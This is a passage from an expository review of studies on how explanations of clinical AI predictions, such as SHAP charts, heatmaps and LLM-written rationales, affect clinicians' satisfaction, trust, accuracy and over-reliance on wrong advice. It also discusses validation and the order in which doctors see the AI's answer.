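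Satisfaction and acceptance went together across the whole sample, but not in every department. Among clinicians in surgical departments, average satisfaction with the explanation rose from 18.0 to 25.7 with SHAP values and to 31.0 with the interpretation. Their weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.50 and then 0.58, which was not a significant change (P = .67). In emergency departments, weight of advice nearly doubled, from 0.43 to 0.83. A hospital that surveyed its surgeons about the new explanations could easily overestimate the effect on their orders.

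No group saw the written interpretation without the SHAP values, so the study can't show whether the text alone would have persuaded clinicians as much as the two together. Greater acceptance also doesn't mean better decisions, because the weight of advice rises in the same way when a clinician follows wrong advice.

The result also depends on the quality of the interpretations. A clinician might follow a fluent interpretation just as readily if it reversed the direction of a SHAP value.

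### Separating the wording from the content

A clinical interpretation uses sentences instead of the bars in a SHAP chart, and it adds medical meaning. If clinicians prefer the interpretation, either difference could be the reason.

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of an explanation's content and format, using QCancer, a tool that estimates cancer risk. In earlier research, British GPs who saw QCancer's estimates changed their inclination to refer a patient 26% of the time, but reversed their decision only 3% of the time. A chart of feature weights did not make GPs trust or use the tool more.

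Rago and colleagues compared SHAP values with a simpler occlusion score, which is the change in predicted risk when one feature goes back to a healthy baseline and the others stay the same. One invented patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with difficulty swallowing, has a predicted risk of 31.9%. Her occlusion score for difficulty swallowing is 30.8 points, so without that symptom her predicted risk would be about 1.1%.

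Occlusion scores are easy to put into a sentence, and the researchers showed them both as charts and as text. They showed SHAP values only as charts because they could not find a short sentence that represented the values fairly.

The occlusion text will also mislead readers who take its scores as portions of the patient's 31.9% total risk. It says that difficulty swallowing increased the risk by 30.793%, age by 28.743%, and so on. The six scores shown for her add up to about 108 percentage points, more than three times her total risk, because the features strengthen one another and each score counts that shared effect in full.

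The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each compared the SHAP chart with one version of the occlusion scores and rated their own understanding from 0 to 10:

| Group | SHAP chart | Occlusion chart | Occlusion text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

The public rated the two charts about equally and the text roughly a point higher, which suggests that format made the difference. The students rated occlusion text and occlusion charts almost the same, but they trusted the occlusion chart significantly more than the SHAP chart. This suggests that, if anything, they preferred the content of the occlusion scores. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often the critical factor, but their conclusion fits the public better than the students, who are closer to clinicians.

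The participants were also asked to pick the correct meaning of the scores from four options. Medical students chose correctly an estimated 24% of the time for SHAP values, no better than guessing, although they had rated their understanding of the chart at 6.18. For occlusion scores, the estimate was about 39%. Clinicians' own reports of how well they understand an explanation are therefore weak evidence that they do. Rago and colleagues also cite Nagendran and co-workers, who found no correlation between how well people said they understood an explanation and how much it influenced them.

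### The same values in different units

An explanation's content can also change when the underlying SHAP values stay the same. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts psychosis risk from interview transcripts and asked 28 clinical experts to rate how interpretable its explanations were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
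| Transcript with highlighted words | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Written narrative | 4.08 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart and narrative | 4.32 |

The first and third rows are both bar charts of SHAP values. Averaging the values by symptom, so that the chart shows "suspiciousness" instead of isolated words, raised the rating by 1.5 points without any explanatory text. This gain is less certain than some others, because Fong and colleagues report significant gains over the first two formats only for the last three in the table. If they had compared only the word chart with the narrative, they could have attributed the whole improvement to prose.

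Respondents favored the chart and narrative together, but the difference from text alone was not significant. The questionnaire also called the system "very exciting" and invited respondents to become advisers on the paper, which may have made their answers more favorable.

Other comparisons also change several things at once. In *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, participants rated plain-language explanations 8.09 for clarity, compared with 6.39 for a baseline with technical SHAP data. But the plain-language system was also designed to respond to emotion, so the plain language may not account for the whole gain.

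Some surveys don't compare different kinds of explanation. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists said that text reports based on SHAP values increased their trust, but they might have said the same about a chart.

### What clinicians ask for

In interviews, clinicians often say they want a quick overview first. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German heart-care professionals a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Each saw the same prediction explained by a SHAP chart, a table of "what if" changes to the patient's laboratory values, and a short text rule. Twelve ranked the SHAP chart first, mostly because they could read it quickly.

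The chart did better than the text rule, but it also showed more than the two laboratory values the rule used. Many participants complained that the rule was too simple or told them what they already knew. A text with the same content as the chart might have done better than the rule.

They also wanted more detail when a prediction looked doubtful. Eight favoured combining explanations, and one suggested showing the SHAP chart by default and the "what if" table on a click. The table needed clearer labels, since six people misread its separate scenarios as measurements over time. Some also worried that it could suggest bad treatment, such as a transfusion just to raise haemoglobin and lower the predicted risk.

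Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts whether hospital patients will deteriorate. Thirty wanted to see only the few most important features, and 18 wanted several types of explanation together. Another 23 people started the survey but didn't finish it, so the results may over-represent people with more patience for explanations.

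Brown and colleagues also asked clinicians to rank the five features they thought mattered most, and let them revise the ranking after each explanation. After seeing an importance map, clinicians made an average of only 0.81 changes. They said the maps increased their trust in the model, but they mostly kept their own view of the patient.

Clinicians' preference for combined explanations may depend on the case. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh, all with less than five years' experience, judged explanations of pregnancy risks in three cases. In 30 of 42 choices, they preferred SHAP values combined with a model based on "fuzzy" rules, which allow for degrees of risk. Eleven clinicians chose the combination in each of the first two cases, but only eight did in the complex third case, where the other six chose SHAP values alone.

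Clinicians who want text generally want it short. Some experts who rated the psychosis explanations asked for bullet points instead of paragraphs. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), adding text to SHAP charts helped lay readers most. Experts saw little difference between generic text and text tailored to the case, and cared more about brevity.

The heart specialists also asked for trends and normal ranges. One said that a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but a tenfold rise would prompt an immediate call to the patient. Normal ranges are easy to add, but they can seem to contradict the SHAP values beside them, as with the earlier patient whose slightly raised urea lowered her predicted risk. The display would have to show what the patient is being compared with in each figure, or a clinician could reasonably conclude that the software had made a mistake.

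## Whether the explanations make clinicians more accurate

Following an AI's advice makes a clinician more accurate only when the advice is right, so an experiment on accuracy needs cases with known answers and both right and wrong advice. Kayser and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2024 and tested the pairing directly by comparing a written rationale, a heatmap, both together and neither.

### Advice that is wrong three times in ten

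The participants were 85 medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of the four conditions, with the conditions in random order. For each X-ray, they saw some patient context, one finding that the AI suggested (such as pneumonia) and the explanation, if there was one. They then said whether the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present. Three radiologists had decided the correct answers beforehand by majority vote, and the researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was right about 70% of them.

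Participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but all four conditions used the same image network, a DenseNet (a 2017 design) with a small text decoder. A current vision-language model would write more fluently and perhaps err less often, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer systems.

The radiologists also rated the medical correctness of the text, the heatmap and the pair separately. The researchers called the lower half poor and the upper half good, which gives four combinations:

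| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Revealing: the AI suggests collapsed lung tissue, and the weak explanation gives the mistake away | Misleading: the AI suggests bleeding into the air sacs, and the explanation makes it sound right |
| Right advice | Confusing: the AI correctly suggests aspiration, but the explanation casts doubt on it | Convincing: the AI correctly suggests pneumonia and explains it well |

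The quality of the explanation matches the quality of the advice in the revealing and convincing cases. A poor explanation counts as a match when the advice is wrong, because a clinician given wrong advice is better off if the explanation looks wrong too.

### What the text did alone and what the pair did

Averaged over all the films, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI's advice was wrong, participants who saw text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a heatmap alone. Over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong, was worst when the text was good. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than those who saw no explanation.

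The same readiness to agree helped participants when the AI's advice was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, they scored 6.6 points higher with text alone than with the heatmap, and 5.7 points higher than with both. Overall, participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they had text alone and 63.8% on average in the other conditions. The text seems to have made them more likely to accept the AI's answer without helping them much to tell whether it was right, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

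The pair did best when the explanation matched the advice:

| Condition | Accuracy in matched cases |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 76.5% |
| No explanation | 77.3% |
| Heatmap alone | 79.1% |
| Text and heatmap | 83.6% |

Only the first figure appears directly in the paper. The others are calculated from the pair's reported leads of 7.1 points over text, 6.3 over no explanation and 4.5 over the heatmap. All the figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for each participant's skill and each film's difficulty.

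Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. When they adjusted for this in an appendix, some effects lost significance, but the gain from pairing text with maps in matched cases remained significant. Before the adjustment, that gain had a p-value below .005 against no explanation. Text's losses when the AI's advice was wrong are reported only as p < .05, and results like these often lose significance after such an adjustment. The over-reliance finding is therefore plausible but less secure than its prominence in the paper suggests.

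Participants' ratings give some evidence of how the heatmap helped. When participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated heatmaps as more useful the less medically correct the heatmaps were, but they did not rate text this way. A red patch over the wrong part of the chest is easier to recognise as a warning than a wrong sentence about an opacity, which still reads like a radiology report.

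### How often the explanation has to match

A doctor can't tell in advance whether she is looking at a matched case, because she would need to know already whether the advice was right. In mismatched cases the pair lowered accuracy by 3.9 points (p = .06). If it gains 6.3 points in the others, it pays off when more than about 38% of explanations match the advice:

0.38 × 6.3 ≈ 0.62 × 3.9

Elsewhere, the paper reports a gain of 4.3 points for the pair without a clear baseline, and that figure would raise the threshold to about 48%. The researchers chose cases to spread the explanation ratings as evenly as possible. They also note that wrong advice generally comes with explanations that are less correct, so the pair might work better on an ordinary set of films than on this selection. A hospital could estimate the share for its own system by having radiologists rate a sample.

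### What the study varied

Kayser and colleagues varied the medical correctness of the explanations. "Matched" here means that a good explanation came with correct advice or a poor one with incorrect advice. They didn't test whether the heatmap or the text reflected what the network had done, or measure whether the two pointed to the same part of the film. The study therefore can't confirm that participants caught errors by noticing a conflict between the text and the heatmap.

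This matters for a model with a hidden flaw, such as the one that relies on the word PORTABLE. A radiologist would rate a faithful heatmap of that model as poor, so a film where it correctly predicts pneumonia would count as confusing. The heatmap could alert the hospital to the flaw, but a reader study of single cases would measure only its effect on the participant's accuracy on that film, which it would probably lower.

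The researchers used the explanations the model produced instead of writing a good and a poor one for each film and assigning them at random, so films with good explanations may differ from films with poor ones in other ways. The text, the heatmap and the pair were each rated separately, so the matched cases were not exactly the same films in every condition. For the condition with no explanation, the researchers had to sort films by the average of the other three ratings. The adjustment for difficulty helps account for differences between the films but may not remove their effect.

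### Preferences and reading times

After the 80 films, participants ranked the four systems. Text alone had the best average rank (1.85), followed by text with the heatmap (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and the heatmap alone (3.11). Text with the heatmap got slightly more first places than text alone (40.0% against 38.9%). Participants thought the heatmap system was 17% less accurate than the text system, though the two gave equally accurate advice. When the advice was wrong, participants were least accurate with text alone, the system they ranked best on average.

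Participants took 36.0 seconds per film with no explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Showing both therefore added about 7 seconds per film, or about nine and a half minutes over 80 films. Text alone added 6.8 seconds, and including the heatmap as well added only another 0.3, which was not a significant difference.

### Skin photographs, with 623 lay people and 153 doctors

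Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, also found that text makes people more likely to follow the AI's answer, at least if they have no medical training. The figures here are from the December 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

In the first of two experiments, 623 members of the public each judged whether the skin marks in 12 photographs were harmless moles or melanomas. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. One group saw nothing more, while each of the other groups also saw either a Grad-CAM heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a text explanation. No group saw text and a heatmap together, so the study provides no direct evidence about combining them.

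Accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The changes for each group, in percentage points, depended on whether the AI was right:

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every explanation that increased the accuracy gain when the AI was right also increased the loss when it was wrong. Text still improved accuracy more overall than the prediction alone (+7.7 points versus +4.8) because the AI was right five times out of six. On these numbers, text would lose this advantage if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time, assuming people reacted to it in the same way. The overall differences between explanations were not significant, but the extra loss from text when the AI was wrong was significant (p = .035).

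The text came from GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023, which had to justify a separate classifier's prediction. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match, a standard warning sign. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may also have encouraged a confident tone.

### Were the doctors resilient?

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Their first answer was correct only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 points. This time the gain was smallest when text was added, at 17.7 points compared with about 25.8 for the prediction alone, though the difference could easily be chance (p = .268).

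Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians. It may have, but a wrong prediction can only lower accuracy on cases the physician would otherwise have gotten right, and these physicians started out right only about one time in nine. The members of the public started at about 70%, so their accuracy could drop much more.

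A group of 320 medical students also did the harder task, and comparing them with the physicians gives better evidence about expertise. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning correct only when the AI was (p = .037). The label is rough, though, because a doctor who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance of missing both of two cases that the AI got wrong, and would then look deferential.

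Text explanations did have one clear benefit for the physicians that a count of correct diagnoses doesn't measure. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.494 with text, compared with 0.084 without the AI. A doctor who knows when she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague.

### Radiologists reading GPT-4's reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues got a more favourable result for text in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, April 2026). In their experiment, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed their answers as free text. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to receive no AI advice, a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading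 to one diagnosis. The advice came from an early 2024 version of GPT-4.

The group with reasoning text was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more accurate than the group with plain answers (0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with lists. The plain answers averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason, so comparing them with the reasoning text is partly a comparison between short and long explanations.

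Reasoning text's lead over plain answers came partly from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned first and in 15 when it answered plainly. The extra case would account for 5 of the 7.2 points if nobody would have solved it alone and everybody followed the advice. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the correctness of the advice in a regression, and reasoning text still did better (p = .016). But when they kept only the cases where the advice was either right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with plain answers, and they found no significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

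The paper concludes that reasoning helps radiologists notice the AI's mistakes, but its figures support this only in comparison with the lists. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with reasoning, 30.6% with plain answers and 80.0% with lists. Compared with plain answers, reasoning neither reduced nor increased over-reliance, which is still a better result than text had in the X-ray study.

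### Why the three experiments differ

| | Kayser and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Spitzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Students and non-specialist doctors | Public; primary care physicians | Radiologists |
| Task | Accept or reject one finding on an X-ray | Mole or melanoma; name a skin condition | Name the diagnosis from CT or MRI |
| Source of the text | Decoder given the prediction | GPT-4V given another model's prediction | GPT-4 reasoning towards its own answer |
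| Share of wrong advice | 30% | 17%; about 21% | 20% with reasoning, 25% with plain answers |
| Text compared with prediction alone | No significant overall difference | Public: larger gains and losses; physicians: no significant difference | 7.2 points more accurate |

The results differ partly because the AI was wrong more often in some studies than in others. If text mainly makes people follow the AI more closely, it will raise accuracy when the AI is nearly always right, but help less or even lower accuracy as errors become more common. The X-ray study had the most AI errors and the least favourable result for text alone.

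Expertise probably matters as well, because someone who has never examined a melanoma can't check whether an irregular border is really there. A radiologist looking at a CT scan can check most of what GPT-4 wrote, and the radiologists in the 2026 experiment had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience.

The source of the text may be the most important difference. A decoder or narrator that starts from a wrong prediction can still write a good description to support it, and the X-ray study included such misleading cases. None of GPT-4's step-by-step answers paired a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation, so the radiologists who read them never saw the combination that did the most harm in the X-ray study. But that condition had only four wrong diagnoses, so this could be chance.

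These comparisons are between whole experiments, so no one can use the published results to separate the three causes. An experiment that gave radiologists and students the same films, with text from both kinds of model, would help considerably.

### A heatmap after the prediction

Most studies of heatmaps don't test whether the heatmap adds anything to the prediction. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024). They recruited 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. For each scan, the doctors gave their own grade, could change it after seeing the AI's prediction, and could change it again after seeing a heatmap.

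Doctors averaged 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw the heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant (p = .35). The AI alone scored 88.0%, so with its help the doctors were about as accurate as the AI.

The heatmap had little effect on individual decisions. After seeing the prediction, doctors switched to the AI's answer in 44 of 759 decisions, and 36 of those switches were correct. After seeing the heatmap, they changed 13 more, 9 of them correctly. Before the heatmap, the doctor and the AI agreed on the same wrong grade in 47 decisions. These are the errors an explanation most needs to expose, but 46 remained after doctors saw the heatmap.

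The researchers chose the heatmap method SmoothGrad because it was the most faithful of the 16 they considered. This was sensible, but none of the 16 had done well on the artificial tumours in Jin's 2022 comparison. The doctors' comments suggest that the heatmap was also hard to challenge because it showed a region without giving a reason, context or description of a clinical feature. A written rationale might have supplied these, but the study didn't include one.

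Everyone saw the three stages in the same order, so the study can't show how a heatmap would affect a doctor who saw it together with the prediction. The AI was also wrong on only 3 of the 25 scans, so there were few mistakes to catch.

### How rarely researchers test for over-reliance

Ud Din and colleagues include the neurosurgeon study in their 2026 review and rate it among the eight with a low risk of bias. They count 23 of 34 studies as showing that explanations improved decisions, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as one example. But 5.2 of those 6.0 points came from the prediction, and the reviewers state clearly elsewhere that the heatmap added no significant improvement. The count of 23 therefore probably mixes the benefit of explanations with the benefit of AI advice, and quoting it alone would overstate what explanations do.

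Only six of the review's 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians against wrong advice. Explanations helped in two, made matters worse in two, had no effect in one and had mixed results in one. In one of the studies where they made matters worse, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even on cases chosen because the AI was wrong. In the other, with 28 clinicians and breast cancer images, accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed.

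Both positive studies came from a group that designed the explanation to slow the clinician down. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases instead of highlighting the image. The studies were small, with 10 and 16 clinicians. Still, language models can write rationales similar to the first design from intensive-care records, giving reasons to expect survival and reasons to expect death, and these would be worth testing on doctors.

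A larger experiment fell outside the review's criteria because its explanations were hand-drawn. In it, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions reduced their over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Another study outside the criteria tracked physicians' eyes and found that they did not spend more time looking at the explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe. If clinicians don't examine explanations more closely when it matters most, more accurate explanations will help less than their designers expect.

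Few results come from real wards. In the one real-time deployment that Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps for possible COVID-19 pneumonia. The AI was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. A busy doctor can ignore an explanation that participants in an experiment would have to look at before continuing.

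### Should validation come first?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam had predicted much of this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argued that current methods can't show whether a decision about a single patient is sound. Because a heatmap doesn't show what the network found in a region, doctors will tend to assume it found what they would have looked for. They recommended rigorously validating models instead, both in the hospital that built them and in others, and warned against requiring explanations for clinical use. Ghassemi also worked on the dermatology experiment.

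One reply is that validation measures only average accuracy. The tumour-grading model was right on 88% of the scans, and further testing would not show whether a neurosurgeon's current patient was among the other 12%. She does need information specific to the case, but that doesn't show that a heatmap provides it. When her colleagues used the heatmap, it removed one of 47 shared errors.

A second reply is that explanations can expose flaws that validation misses. If a model relies on a mark that appears on films in every hospital that tested it, its accuracy will look fine. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, accepts that heatmaps may reveal a model's reliance on an artefact, but adds that they don't prove a prediction had a clinically valid basis. The chance of finding such flaws is a good reason for a technical team to examine hundreds of heatmaps before a hospital adopts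 a model. This is compatible with the 2021 objection, which concerns decisions about individual patients.

The radiology experiment suggests a third defence, that an explanation might improve a decision without revealing how the model works, because it gives an expert claims she can check. Reasoning text did raise the radiologists' accuracy. But accepting this defence means giving up the idea that the explanation is evidence for the prediction, and measuring the benefit for each system and group of users.

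An AI tool that shows explanations is a different product from one that shows only predictions, so a hospital should validate the version its doctors will see, including on cases where the AI is wrong. Researchers seldom do this. The dermoscopy review cites a survey of 37 studies that applied explanation methods to images of skin cancer, and only three of them examined how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

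### Asking for the clinician's view first

Over-reliance depends partly on when clinicians see the AI's answer. A clinician who sees "pneumonia" before looking at the X-ray may then look for signs of it. A hospital can instead require clinicians to record an opinion before the AI's answer appears.

The neurosurgeons answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and their initial answers differed from it in 144 decisions. They switched to the AI's answer in 36 of the 94 decisions where it was right (38%) and in 8 of the 50 where it was wrong (16%), so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent even without an explanation. But they also kept 58 wrong answers that the AI would have corrected. When the AI is more accurate than the doctor, such caution can cause more errors than it prevents.

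Xu and colleagues compared the two orders. Half of their participants judged each photograph before seeing the AI's answer. The others saw the AI's answer first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was practically the same for the public (p = .650) and for the physicians (p = .572). Seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential members of the public by an average of 8.4 points, though not significantly. Among physicians, the largest rise in that share, 19.0 points, came with text explanations.

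Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for asking the human first. That seems too strong, because accuracy was equal and a physician could easily be labelled deferential by chance. But the result for text does fit the X-ray study, where participants saw the AI's advice and the text immediately and agreed too readily. Nobody has repeated that study with participants recording their own opinion first, so it isn't known whether this step would remove the over-reliance or whether it would also remove some of the pair's advantage.

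However, some evidence supports giving advice early. Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2015 trial with general practitioners and simulated patients, in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis but did little if they came afterwards. The suggestions were meant to widen the doctor's thinking, and a list of possibilities may need to come early to do that. A single confident answer with a persuasive text may be safer if it comes later.

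If doctors give their own opinion first, the software can also show the explanation only when they disagree with the AI. Most of the neurosurgeons would probably have welcomed that. Two thirds of them wanted an explanation for fewer than 30% of the scans, and they asked for one more often when the AI contradicted them. This would save time, but it wouldn't help with errors that the doctor and the AI share. In 39 of the 759 decisions, both had independently given the same wrong grade, so the software would have shown no explanation.
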